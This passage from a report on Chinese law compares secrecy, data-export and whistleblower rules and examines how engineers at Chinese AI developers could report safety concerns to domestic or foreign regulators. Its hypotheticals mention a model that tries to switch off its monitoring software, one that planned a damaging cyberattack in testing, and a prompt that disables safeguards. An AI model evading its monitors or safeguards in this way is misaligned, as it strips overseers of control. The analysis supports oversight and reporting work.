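Western countries do not generally protect people who leak classified information either. The EU's whistleblower Directive leaves national secrecy rules in place, and the US Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover federal employees who give classified documents to the press. The US Espionage Act has some of the same vagueness as Chinese law, since it protects "information relating to the national defense" whether or not it is classified. American courts have not accepted a public-interest defence. An American engineer who gave a foreign government details of a classified weapons model could expect a long prison sentence.

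The systems differ more in how they treat information that belongs to a private company. Under the US executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Separate laws cover exceptions such as nuclear weapons data. A company's own test of a commercial model would normally fall outside the US system. The Chinese definition has no such requirement, although an authorised institution still has to classify the information.

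American federal employees can also lawfully go to an inspector general, an official who investigates government agencies, to report wrongdoing that involves classified information. China's State Secrets Law and its implementing regulations set up no equivalent. The American executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. The Chinese regulations set a narrower limit, under which officials may not classify matters that the law requires them to publish.

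In an American espionage trial, the jury decides whether the information related to national defence, whereas in a Chinese case the defendant depends on the secrecy administration, which is responsible for protecting secrets, to certify whether the information was a state secret.

### Publishing a whistleblowing policy

The State Secrets Law does not forbid companies from publishing their whistleblowing policies. A policy that explains who receives reports, how quickly they respond and how the company prevents retaliation does not normally contain state secrets. The vague definitions in espionage law don't change this, because general rules for handling complaints reveal nothing about national security.

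Article 35 comes closest to being an obstacle. It requires state bodies and institutions that handle state secrets to review information before publishing it, and the implementing regulations require them to check each item. A company with a military contract might have to remove the name of a classified project or the contact details of a secure office from its policy. It could still publish the rest and tell staff to report classified matters through a separate, cleared channel. A company that handles no state secrets does not have to carry out this review.

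## Data-security law and reports sent abroad

An employee who sends evidence to a foreign regulator can break Chinese law even if the evidence contains no state secret. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, restricts what people in China may send to foreign authorities, and it covers far more of an AI company's records than secrecy law does.

### Ordinary, important and core data

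Article 3 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), in DigiChina's English translation, defines data as any record of information "in electronic or other form", which includes both a test log on a server and a page of handwritten notes. Article 21 grades data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that a leak or misuse would cause.

The highest grade is core data, which concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Below it comes important data, which ministries and regions are supposed to list in catalogues. Everything else is ordinary data. The law does not define important data, but State Council regulations in force since January 2025 define it as data from particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger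 national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if it leaked. A national standard from 2024 adds that data affecting only one organisation or individual citizens is generally not important data.

Most of an AI developer's records are probably ordinary. Text collected from public websites to train a chatbot would rarely qualify as important data, but a large set of hospital records or detailed maps might. Test results showing that a model flatters its users are also ordinary. Detailed results showing how a model helped with a biological weapon fit the 2025 definition much better, because a leak could endanger public health. Details of a security flaw could be important data if the model helps run a power grid, whereas a flaw in a chatbot's payment page mainly affects the company and its customers.

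Under rules from March 2024, a company does not have to seek a security assessment for exporting important data unless the authorities have told it that the data is important or have said so publicly. An engineer at the company, however, may not know what the authorities have told it.

In serious cases, a company that sends important data abroad without the required assessment can be fined up to 10 million yuan, and the people responsible up to 1 million. The Chinese text of Article 46 includes this higher range, but DigiChina's English version omits it. The restriction on important data applies whether the recipient is a regulator, a researcher or a newspaper. Article 36 applies to fewer recipients but covers all records, including trivial ones.

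### Article 36, phrase by phrase

The second sentence of Article 36 forbids "domestic organizations and individuals" from providing data stored in mainland China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) classifies Article 36 as a blocking statute, the legal term for a rule that limits how far people in one country can cooperate with another country's authorities.

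The phrase "domestic organizations and individuals" includes employees as well as companies. Earlier drafts did not specify where the person or organization providing the data had to be. The final text covers only providers in China, although Article 2 separately allows China to pursue people abroad whose handling of data harms its national security.

In the Data Security Law, "provide" includes volunteering information. *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?* (Zhou, Li and Chen, 2021) reports that the first two drafts restricted only responses to a foreign authority's request. The final version dropped that condition, so a whistleblower cannot defend herself by arguing that no one requested the files.

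Article 36 applies to "data stored within the mainland territory", so whether it covers a record depends on where the record is kept. According to Zhou and colleagues, it does not generally apply to data that a company generates in China but collects and stores directly on servers abroad, such as case files in whistleblowing software hosted overseas. If a Chinese developer stored its European customers' incident reports only in Frankfurt, Article 36 would probably not cover them. Moving files from China to Frankfurt just before making a report would be riskier, because other rules govern the export itself.

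The phrase "justice or law enforcement institutions" covers courts and police, and Mayer Brown's *Cross-Border Transfer of Evidence from Mainland China under International Commercial Dispute Resolution* (2024) explains that it generally covers foreign securities regulators too. In one of the firm's own cases, China's justice ministry treated a private arbitration tribunal as a foreign judicial body. Hong Kong also counts as foreign for this purpose, so an engineer at Z.ai, which is listed there, might need approval to send internal test results to the city's securities regulator.

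The phrase "without the approval of the competent authorities" leaves a lawful route, but an anonymous whistleblower could hardly use it. The law does not say which authority decides. Mayer Brown describes an application from around autumn 2022 in which the justice ministry reviewed the evidence with the Supreme People's Court and the cyberspace authority. The review had no fixed deadline, and such reviews can take months. Applicants may have to submit a list of the evidence and an assessment of the risks of sending it abroad. An employee who applied would have to reveal her plan to Chinese officials before reporting to the foreign regulator.

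Lawyers disagree about how much data needs approval. Some read Article 36 literally, as covering even a single email or photograph. The justice ministry reportedly told people who asked that evidence could be sent abroad without approval if it contained no important data and did not involve personal information on a large scale. Mayer Brown warns that no legal document confirms this exemption.

The fines in Article 48 are designed for companies. A company that breaks Article 36 can be fined between 100,000 and 1 million yuan, and the staff directly responsible between 10,000 and 100,000. In serious cases, the maximums rise to 5 million for the company and 500,000 for the staff. The article does not specify which range applies to an employee who acts alone and against her employer's wishes. If officials treated her as the main offender, she could face the range meant for companies.

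Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, contains a parallel rule for personal information stored in China. It applies to "personal information handlers", meaning those who decide why and how to use the information. The company would normally be the handler of its users' chat logs. An employee who copied those logs for her own report might become a handler too, because she would be deciding why and how to use them. Removing names and other identifying details would help her under Article 41 but not under Article 36.

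Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is a similar rule, limiting when companies may hand over personal data in response to an order from a foreign court or authority. The Chinese rule is much broader, since it covers every kind of data and applies even when nobody has demanded the data.

### A report from Hangzhou

Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou works for a Chinese developer that sells its model in Europe and California. She learns that the safety documents the company prepared for European regulators leave out a test in which the model planned a damaging cyberattack. She considers telling the authorities in California or the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

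The AI Office opened a whistleblowing channel in November 2025. People who work with an AI provider can use it anonymously, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and normally gives feedback within three months. The engineer could use the channel from China, because it is open to people working outside the EU (AIWI, *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced*, 2025), but she would have to write in an official EU language.

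#### Is the AI Office a law enforcement body?

The EU's AI Office probably counts as a foreign law enforcement body under Article 36. The office investigates breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page refers to the office's "enforcement powers". The Chinese word for law enforcement in Article 36, *zhifa*, is also commonly used for administrative regulators. The engineer could argue that the EU is not a foreign country and that the office is not a police force, but the justice ministry's treatment of the arbitration tribunal suggests that officials would not read the phrase so narrowly.

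California's SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General or to a federal authority. The Attorney General is plainly a law enforcement official, so there is less doubt that Article 36 would cover a report to that office. Article 36 would probably not cover a report to Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies and tests models but cannot punish companies. Espionage law and the limits on exporting important data could still apply to such a report.

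#### Does a description count as data?

If the engineer uploads the test log, she is providing data. Her case is better if she explains from memory what happened, because the law defines data as a record and her memory is not one. But a written report is itself a record. She can say it was never stored in China if she types it straight into the European tool, but not if she first saves a draft on her laptop in Hangzhou. Officials could also say that copying figures out of a log "provides" the log's contents, in any form.

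A short, general account is therefore safer than documents, but it is harder for the AI Office to check. Ordinary advice to whistleblowers may not suit her. In their guide to the EU's whistleblower Directive, Koivula and Koch suggest that photographing a screen with a personal device is generally safer than taking a screenshot on work equipment. In China, the photograph would be another record stored in the country, and taking it could count as improperly acquiring a trade secret.

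#### Would foreign law protect her?

European law would not protect her job. The Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, but AIWI explains that it protects people from retaliation if EU law governs their contracts. Koivula and Koch say that citizenship does not matter. A Chinese citizen working for the same developer in Berlin under a German contract could therefore qualify.

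SB 53 is even less use to her. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the law protects only employees with contracts under California law. It also applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed that threshold.

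An American stock market listing would not solve the problem. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer at Siemens's Chinese subsidiary, who said the company had dismissed him for reporting suspected bribery. Siemens's shares were listed in New York, but the court held that the whistleblower protection he relied on did not apply to events outside the United States. If an Alibaba engineer in Hangzhou reported to the American securities regulator, a retaliation claim could fail for the same reason, and the report might also breach Article 36.

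Her main protection would be the AI Office's promise of confidentiality. According to AIWI, only three staff members receive reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share her identity, though AIWI cannot verify how this works in practice. Even if the AI Office kept her identity secret, the company might work out who she was if only four people knew about the test and the office then asked the company for it.

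China is not publicly known to have punished an individual under Article 36 for reporting to a foreign regulator. The best-known dispute over reporting a technical danger to a foreign organisation arose under different rules, and the authorities penalised the company.

### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

China's rules on security flaws in software, hardware and other network products took effect on 1 September 2021, the same day as the Data Security Law. The industry ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security had issued them in July. A company that discovers a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry's information-sharing platform within two days. If the flaw comes from another supplier's component, the company must also tell that supplier immediately. People who find flaws may not pass unpublished details to foreign organisations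 or individuals, except to the product's provider.

Less than three months later, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer on Alibaba Cloud's security team, found a flaw in Log4j, free software that a huge number of Java applications use to record events. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. Security specialists later gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

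On 24 November Chen emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit whose volunteers maintain Log4j. He followed the normal practice of telling maintainers about a flaw privately and giving them time to prepare a fix. According to Bloomberg, he wrote again on 8 December to warn that Chinese security chat groups were already discussing the details. Apache announced a fix within days, as attacks spread around the world.

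The industry ministry said it had learned of the flaw from other cybersecurity organisations on 9 December, 15 days after Chen's first email. On 22 December the *21st Century Business Herald*, a Chinese business newspaper, reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information about cyber threats. The ministry faulted the company for not reporting the flaw promptly and said it would reconsider the partnership after the suspension, depending on what the company had improved.

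Alibaba Cloud replied that it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to manage such reports better. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that Chen told Apache in the first email that the flaw would have a major impact. Perhaps the security team understood the danger but the people responsible for dealing with the ministry did not.

Chen was allowed to tell Apache about the flaw because Apache provided Log4j. The ministry's complaint was that Alibaba Cloud had not told the ministry as well. The published facts therefore do not support citing the case as proof that China punishes engineers for warning foreigners, as people sometimes do. It is also unclear whether the two-day deadline applied, because Log4j was Apache's product. The ministry could answer that Alibaba Cloud's own services contained Log4j and therefore had the flaw too.

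The penalty was also mild. Alibaba Cloud lost a role in a government programme for six months. There are no reports of a fine, or of the authorities or the company punishing Chen. He wasn't a whistleblower in the usual sense, since he was doing his job and accused nobody of wrongdoing.

The case shows that the authorities expect to hear early about serious technical dangers and will hold a company responsible if they don't. This gives companies good reason to make engineers clear every outside report with a central team. Such a rule could help a company meet the two-day deadline, but it could also delay a warning that managers would rather keep quiet and give the company grounds to discipline an engineer who reported without clearance.

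Whether these rules apply to an AI safety problem depends on whether it counts as a security flaw. A weakness that lets an outsider steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, clearly does. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon probably doesn't, because the software has not malfunctioned. A prompt that reliably switches off a model's safeguards is a less clear case. If the authorities treated it as a flaw, an engineer could not legally send the unpublished details to the AI Office, even if she found a way around Article 36.

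### Credit for reports to outside safety bodies

Two of the Future of Life Institute's 29 sub-indicators depend directly on these limits. "AI Safety Coordination" gives credit for protecting people who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators. "External Reporting Information & Rights" covers whether the policy describes outside channels, states that staff can use them without reporting internally first, and explains the legal protection staff have. The three Chinese companies scored zero on both. Full marks on both would add 0.75 to a company's policy quality score, which is more than Alibaba's current score.

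Neither item requires the outside body to be foreign, so a Chinese company could seek the points by protecting reports to the Cyberspace Administration, since Article 36 does not restrict those reports. The company would need to mention AI risks explicitly. OpenAI received 10 for informing staff about outside channels but 0 for AI Safety Coordination, so a general statement that employees may contact regulators may not earn the AI Safety Coordination points.

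The Cyberspace Administration alone may not be enough for full marks, since the item mentions both safety bodies and regulators. China's nearest counterpart to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research organisations launched in 2025, which has no publicly known channel for reports from company employees. A company's policy could still protect staff who contacted the association, but trade-secret law might not, because its whistleblower exception covers reports to state bodies and organisations with administrative functions.

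A Chinese body could satisfy the sub-indicator without being a good place to report. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that any agency receiving such reports have technical AI expertise, accept anonymous disclosures, meet fixed deadlines and publish figures on case outcomes. FLI's item measures only what the company promises its staff, so a company could earn all ten points for protecting reports to a body that never answers them.

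Protection for reports to foreign bodies would have to be more limited. A company can promise not to dismiss an engineer who contacts the AI Office, but it cannot give her the approval that Article 36 requires. An unqualified invitation to send documents abroad could therefore mislead her into breaking the law. The company could protect foreign reports that Chinese law permits, explain which records need approval and offer to apply for it on her behalf. It could offer broader protection to staff at its European subsidiaries, because Article 36 does not apply when they report on records kept in Europe. The Directive already requires subsidiaries with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel.

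## Official reporting channels

An engineer who reports to a Chinese authority avoids most of the legal risk of contacting a foreign one. China has hotlines and websites for reporting many kinds of wrongdoing, and some pay rewards. No authority is known to have set one up for dangerous AI models, so an engineer with a safety concern has to find the channel that covers the closest subject.

### What each channel covers

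The Cyberspace Administration runs the 12377 hotline for illegal or harmful online content and the 12387 hotline for cybersecurity incidents. The market regulator takes reports about products and business practices on 12315, and labour authorities handle complaints about employers. People can bring grievances and suggestions to government and Communist Party offices through the petition system. The Ministry of State Security runs 12339 for reports of spying and other threats to national security.

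| Channel | Subject matter | Anonymous reports | Duty to protect identity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration, 12377 | Illegal or harmful online content, such as pornography, fraud and rumours | Generally accepted | Yes, for reports under the Cybersecurity Law | Limited, mainly for reports of pornography |
| Cyberspace Administration, 12387 | Cybersecurity incidents that have caused harm | Not specified | Yes, under the Cybersecurity Law | None specified |
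| Market regulator, 12315 | Product quality, false advertising, unfair competition, monopolies | Accepted | Yes | Up to 1 million yuan a case for major violations |
| Labour inspection, 12333 | Wages, working hours, contracts, social insurance | Accepted for reports of violations, but workers complaining about their own treatment must give their names | Yes | Possible if the report supplies the main evidence of a major violation |
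| Petition offices | Almost anything the government is responsible for | Normally not accepted | Officials may not pass an accusation to the accused | Possible for contributions to the public interest |
| State security, 12339 | Spying and other acts that endanger national security | Accepted | Yes, with protection for reporters and close relatives in danger | From under 10,000 yuan to over 100,000 |

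The 12377 hotline is connected with China's main AI regulator, but it handles reports about online content, so it is of limited use to an AI engineer. A member of the public could use it to report a chatbot that writes fraudulent messages, but an unpublished test result would fall outside its scope.

The 12387 line receives reports under incident-reporting rules that took effect on 1 November 2025. The rules define an incident as an event that harms a network, an information system or its data and has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. Possible causes include software defects and human error. The theft of a model's weights could qualify, but a test showing that the model might one day help someone commit theft would not, because no harm has occurred.

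An engineer could not use labour inspection to report a dangerous model, but she could use it to report an employment contract that sets an illegal penalty for criticising the company. If the model controlled machinery that might injure her colleagues, she could try reporting the model to 12350, the work safety hotline.

### Rights to report

Article 12 of the Data Security Law gives any person or organisation the right to report violations of that law. The authority that receives a report must handle it promptly, keep the reporter's details confidential and protect their lawful rights. The Cybersecurity Law contains a similar right to report conduct that endangers cybersecurity, and requires an authority that receives a report outside its responsibilities to forward it to the authority responsible.

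The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, keeps this right and adds an article on AI. The new article directs the state to improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. Because these duties fall on the state, the article gives employees no new company violations to report.

Article 65 of the Personal Information Protection Law covers the unlawful handling of personal information. Unlike the other two laws, it requires the authority to tell the reporter the result. It does not mention keeping the reporter's identity confidential.

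All three laws give an engineer the same right to report as a customer or a passer-by. The Chinese rights do not depend on having a job, which is an advantage because Ganz and Koch warn that whistleblower statutes can exclude people who work on AI as volunteers. However, the laws do not address retaliation by an employer. The instruction to protect a reporter's lawful rights is addressed to officials, and an engineer's remedies for dismissal come from employment law.

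The 2023 measures on generative AI services are also designed for the public. Article 15 requires providers to set up a complaints channel, publish how long they take to reply and tell people the outcome. Article 18 lets users report unlawful services to the authorities. A company can comply with both articles without having a whistleblowing policy for the people who build its models. The measures also exclude models that a company has not offered to the public in China, so they do not apply before release, when an engineer's warning would be most useful.

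### Duties on companies

Companies themselves must report some problems to the authorities. Under the incident rules, network operators must report a relatively serious incident, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information, within four hours, or within one hour if they operate critical infrastructure. A generative AI provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Separate rules set deadlines for reporting software flaws.

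These duties differ from whistleblower rights because the company decides who writes the report and what goes in it. An engineer who thinks the report is misleading has no right to add her own account. The duties still help her indirectly, because if the company hides an incident it had to report, she can report that violation to the authorities.

Individuals have fewer duties. The National Security Law requires citizens to report clues about activities that endanger national security. The Work Safety Law requires employees to report accident hazards immediately to a manager or safety officer, who must deal with them. Neither duty clearly covers a dangerous capability in a commercial model, so an engineer who doesn't report one would usually not be breaking the law.

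### Rewards for insiders

The Chinese government has endorsed employee whistleblowing in general terms. In September 2019 the State Council published a guiding opinion on how officials should supervise companies. It called for a system for whistleblowers and other insiders, with large rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations or major hidden risks. "Hidden risks" could include dangers that are not yet illegal. But a guiding opinion is an instruction to government departments, and an engineer fired for reporting could not rely on it to challenge her dismissal.

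The market regulator and the finance ministry implemented part of this policy through reward rules that took effect in December 2021. The rules cover major violations, meaning those that lead to prosecution or heavy penalties such as closure or a large fine. The reward is 5, 3 or 1 per cent of the money the authorities collect, depending mainly on the quality of the evidence, and is capped at 1 million yuan a case. Officials can pay insiders more if the local finance department agrees. People who report anonymously can claim a reward by arranging a code with the regulator.

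The rewards are small for an AI engineer. If her company advertised a model as having passed safety tests it had failed, it could be fined up to 2 million yuan for misleading claims, and she could receive at most 100,000 yuan before any increase for insiders. That is little more than a month's pay for an engineer earning 80,000 yuan a month. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in cases worth over $1 million, with no fixed cap on the amount.

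To earn the top rate she would also need direct evidence, and copying her employer's files could expose her to a trade-secret claim.

### Dangers that break no rule

Most of these channels deal with violations or harm that has already occurred, but many of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers are neither. Suppose a company finds in testing that a new model tries to switch off the software monitoring it. The company records the result honestly, breaks no rule and decides to release the model anyway. An engineer thinks the release is reckless.

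Most of the hotlines would probably do little for her, because the result is not harmful online content or a labour violation, and it counts as an incident only if the model damages a real system. The market regulator could act on false claims about the model's safety, but the company has made none.

The state-security hotline is harder to rule out because Chinese officials increasingly discuss AI as a security matter. In an April 2025 essay, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, warned that AI was increasing technological safety risks, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. The newsletter also describes an essay in which Lu Chuanying, a scholar at Tongji University, argues that existential risks from AI belong on the national security agenda. But the hotline is for reports of people endangering national security, and releasing a risky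 product does not clearly do that. Officials would be much more likely to act on a report that someone was using an AI model to plan an attack.

A weapons risk is slightly more likely to fall under an existing right to report. China's Biosecurity Law allows anyone to report acts that endanger biosecurity. If tests showed that a model gave serious help with making a biological weapon, an engineer could argue that releasing the model was such an act. The company could reply that the law was written for laboratories, pathogens and disease control. In spring 2025, AI Safety in China found that Chinese regulations and standards had done little to address the overlap between AI and biosecurity, apart from a framework by a standards body.

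The petition system could accept either concern, because people can use it to make suggestions as well as accusations. The petition office would forward the engineer's letter to the responsible department, which would normally have 60 days to deal with it. If the company planned to release the model the following week, the reply would come too late. The engineer would also have to give her name, and the first official to read her letter would probably know little about AI.

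In China, however, a dangerous model is more likely to break a rule than these examples suggest. The draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, require AI developers to set up or hire ethics committees. The committees must confirm that the technology does not endanger human life. China issued a final trial version in April 2026, which is translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The engineer would have a violation to report if her company hid the test from its committee, but not if the committee saw the result and approved the release.

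The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's main whistleblower statute has the same gap. SB 53 partly closes it for AI companies. A group of scholars has made the clearest Chinese proposal for closing the gap.

### Article 70 of the Model AI Law

Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, leads a group that has been drafting a model AI law since 2023. The group released version 3.0 on 29 March 2025 at a forum hosted by a branch of the China Law Society. Legal Daily (2025), a Chinese legal newspaper, called it a proposed legislative text. The model law is not government legislation or an official draft.

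The group's ideas about reporting have developed considerably. Article 31 of version 1.0, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), gave people the right to report unlawful activity to a national AI authority, but only for products on a "negative list" of AI types that would need a government permit. Article 34 required AI providers to report security incidents. Neither article gave an engineer the right to report a lawful model they thought was dangerous.

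Article 70 of version 3.0 is much broader. As AI Safety in China summarises it, the article has four main parts:

- It protects people who report potential major harm, security risks or violations of the law, such as deliberately distorting the results of a security assessment.
- It requires AI developers, providers and users to set up internal reporting systems.
- It requires the central government departments in charge of AI to create dedicated channels for whistleblowers.
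- It forbids institutions to retaliate and sets penalties for those that do.

The engineer worried about the model that switches off its monitoring would have a good case under this article because she would be reporting a potential major harm. So would an engineer who found that colleagues had deleted the results of a dangerous-capability test, since that is very close to the article's own example. Neither would have to argue that a model test concerned work safety or online content. But penalizing the company would not necessarily get a dismissed engineer her job back.

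AI Safety in China considers Article 70 the most notable governance improvement in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* and sees similarities with draft AI legislation in California. In the record accompanying their multilingual edition, published in June 2025, Zhou, Cao and colleagues also describe the whistleblower protections as new. Version 3.0 appears to be the latest.

It is uncertain whether lawmakers will adopt any of this, because China still has no general AI law. A collection of Chinese AI rules by the South Korean lawyer Kim Kyung-jin (2026), current to 19 July 2026, lists 12 statutes, none of them a general AI law. The State Council included preparing a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan, according to a commentary by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, translated by Geopolitechs.

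The government has since become more enthusiastic about AI legislation. Cao and Jiang (2026) reported in *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* that in March 2026 the legislature's Standing Committee was planning only further research on the subject. Two months later the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI, but the 14 drafts it intended to submit did not include an AI law, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up work on the AI Law, according to the technology site IT Home (2026).

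A national law could help whistleblowers even if it did not mention them. The *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), listed in the AGORA database of AI laws, would require developers to assess and explain the safety risks of their products. If it became law, an engineer could report a company for skipping the assessment.

### Can official channels replace company policies?

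A Chinese company could use the official channels to answer the Future of Life Institute's criticism. The argument would go roughly as follows:

1. An employee who discovers a danger can report it to the state.
2. The state is better able than the company to investigate the danger and put it right.
3. Chinese law protects the employee who reports it.
4. A company whistleblowing policy would therefore add nothing important.

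Some good evidence supports the claim about the state's power to investigate. In July 2018, the drug regulator made a surprise inspection of Changchun Changsheng, a vaccine maker, after a tip that the Chinese press attributed to an employee. The regulator found that the company had falsified production records for a rabies vaccine. The authorities fined the company 9.1 billion yuan and prosecuted its chairwoman. A compliance officer who answered to her could hardly have achieved that. The state channel worked in this case, which resembles an AI company falsifying a safety test.

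But the tip was about drugs, which have a specialised regulator and detailed manufacturing rules. An employee with a concern about an AI model might find no channel that covers it. A company can fill that gap immediately by letting staff report any serious danger, whether or not it breaks a rule. Its specialists may also understand a complicated test result faster than a hotline operator.

The state's independence from the company is an advantage when senior managers are responsible for the problem, but that independence is less certain when officials have an interest in the company's success. In 2025, investment funds backed by the governments of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Z.ai. A local official might therefore receive a complaint about a company that the official's own city partly owned. The engineer could go to a central authority instead, but central officials also want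 Chinese AI companies to succeed.

Sometimes an employee's report would tell the authorities nothing new, because they already know about the wrongdoing and tolerate it. On 2 August 2008, shortly before the Beijing Olympics, the dairy company Sanlu told officials in the city of Shijiazhuang that its baby formula contained melamine, an industrial chemical. The city did not tell the provincial government until 9 September. By then Fonterra, Sanlu's New Zealand shareholder, had alerted its own government, which raised the matter with Beijing. The contaminated milk made about 300,000 children ill, and six died.

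A similar problem could arise with AI. The Cyberspace Administration oversees the security assessments that public chatbots must pass before release, so a report that an approved model is dangerous may also suggest that officials made a mistake. A company policy might not solve this, since Sanlu's managers had also known about the contamination. It would at least give the engineer another place to report, especially if she could reach directors who were not involved in the decision.

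Feedback is also unreliable. A person who reports a misuse of personal information should hear the result, and petitioners normally get a written reply. Under the market regulator's 2019 rules, officials had 15 working days, which they could extend, to decide whether to open a case, and five more to tell the person who made the report, if she had given her name. The reporting provisions of the Data Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law do not require officials to reply. An engineer who hears nothing cannot tell whether officials are investigating her concern, have dismissed it or never understood it, so she has little basis for deciding whether to try another authority. A company, by contrast, can promise her an answer by a fixed date.

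The law only partly protects an employee who reports to officials. Officials must usually keep her name confidential, but the company may still guess who she is, and the laws that give her the right to report offer no specific remedy if it dismisses her. Only the company can promise in advance not to punish her.

The European Union and California protect reports to the authorities and also require many companies to have internal channels. Article 70 of the Chinese model law likewise combines dedicated government channels with compulsory reporting systems inside companies.

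## Policies Chinese companies already have

Article 70 of the model law is only a proposal, but stock-exchange rules already call for some Chinese AI companies to set up internal reporting systems. Z.ai, which scored 0.0 for policy quality in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) index, has told investors that staff can report misconduct anonymously. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer that FLI does not grade, has described a policy under which confidentiality agreements do not stop anyone from reporting to a regulator. Neither company's report reproduces the full policy, and neither mentions AI safety when describing it.

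### What the exchanges require

Under provision D.2.6 of Hong Kong's Corporate Governance Code, a listed company should have a whistleblowing policy and system that let employees, customers and suppliers raise concerns "in confidence and anonymity" (quoted by the law firm MinterEllison, 2024). The concerns can be about "possible improprieties in any matter related to the issuer", meaning the listed company. They go to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts and internal controls, or to another committee with a majority of independent non-executive directors.

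That wording is broad enough to cover many AI safety concerns. An engineer whose colleagues had deleted the results of a dangerous-capability test could call this an impropriety without showing that it broke a law. It would be harder to call it an impropriety if directors had read the results and released the model anyway. The provision also omits much of what FLI looks for. It sets no deadlines, does not forbid retaliation and does not require the company to publish its policy.

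Provision D.2.6, which took effect on 1 January 2022, works on a "comply or explain" basis. A company has to state whether it follows the provision and, if it does not, explain how it achieves good governance by other means. It breaks the listing rules only if it neither follows the provision nor explains. The accounting firm KPMG (2022) therefore overstates the requirement when it describes whistleblowing programmes as "mandatory" for listed companies and listing applicants. The exchange last revised the code with effect from July 2025, and HKEX's *Corporate Governance Guide for Boards and Directors* (2026) still has a section on whistleblowing policies.

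Hong Kong also has rules on what companies disclose in their environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports. Under item B7.2 of the ESG reporting code, companies are expected to describe their whistleblowing procedures and how they implement and monitor them. The item comes under anti-corruption, which covers bribery, extortion, fraud and money laundering. A company that follows this template will describe whistleblowing as a way of catching corrupt staff, even if its policy covers much more.

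Chinese companies with shares listed in New York are also subject to a US rule dating from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires their audit committees to have procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, including confidential, anonymous complaints from employees. The rule is much narrower than the Hong Kong provision. An engineer could use these procedures to report that her company had hidden the cost of a safety incident from its accounts, but the rule does not cover a complaint solely about a model being dangerous.

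### What the companies disclose

The public evidence on the three Chinese companies that FLI grades, and on MiniMax, is as follows:

| | Z.ai | MiniMax | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | ESG report, 2026 | Annual report, 2026 | Code of Ethics, from a 2014 filing | None found |
| Scope | Bribery and corruption | Improper, illegal and fraudulent conduct | Breaches of the law, the Code and group policies | Unknown |
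| Recipient | Committee of senior managers | Supervisor, internal control team or audit committee chair | Compliance officer | Unknown |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | No credit from FLI | Unknown |
| Retaliation | General promise of protection | Forbidden, with examples | Forbidden in general terms | Unknown |
| Reports to regulators | Not mentioned | Protected | No credit from FLI | Unknown |
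| AI safety | Not mentioned as a subject for reports | Not mentioned as a subject for reports | No credit from FLI | Unknown |

### Z.ai's reporting channel

Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). It published its first ESG report in April, about six weeks before FLI stopped collecting evidence.

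Z.ai's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) describes a "Sunshine Management Committee" of senior managers, which receives reports through a dedicated email address. The company promises anonymity and protection against retaliation. It also has a fund that pays cash to people who give their names and supply key evidence that the company can verify. Claiming the money apparently means giving up anonymity, which the market regulator's reward scheme does not require.

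The description is only a few sentences long and appears in a passage on bribery and corruption. It gives no examples of forbidden retaliation, sets no deadline for a reply and does not mention reports to regulators. A committee of senior managers is also a poor recipient for complaints about senior managers. The board's audit committee supervises all of Z.ai's anti-corruption work, so staff may be able to reach independent directors, as D.2.6 recommends, but the company doesn't explain how.

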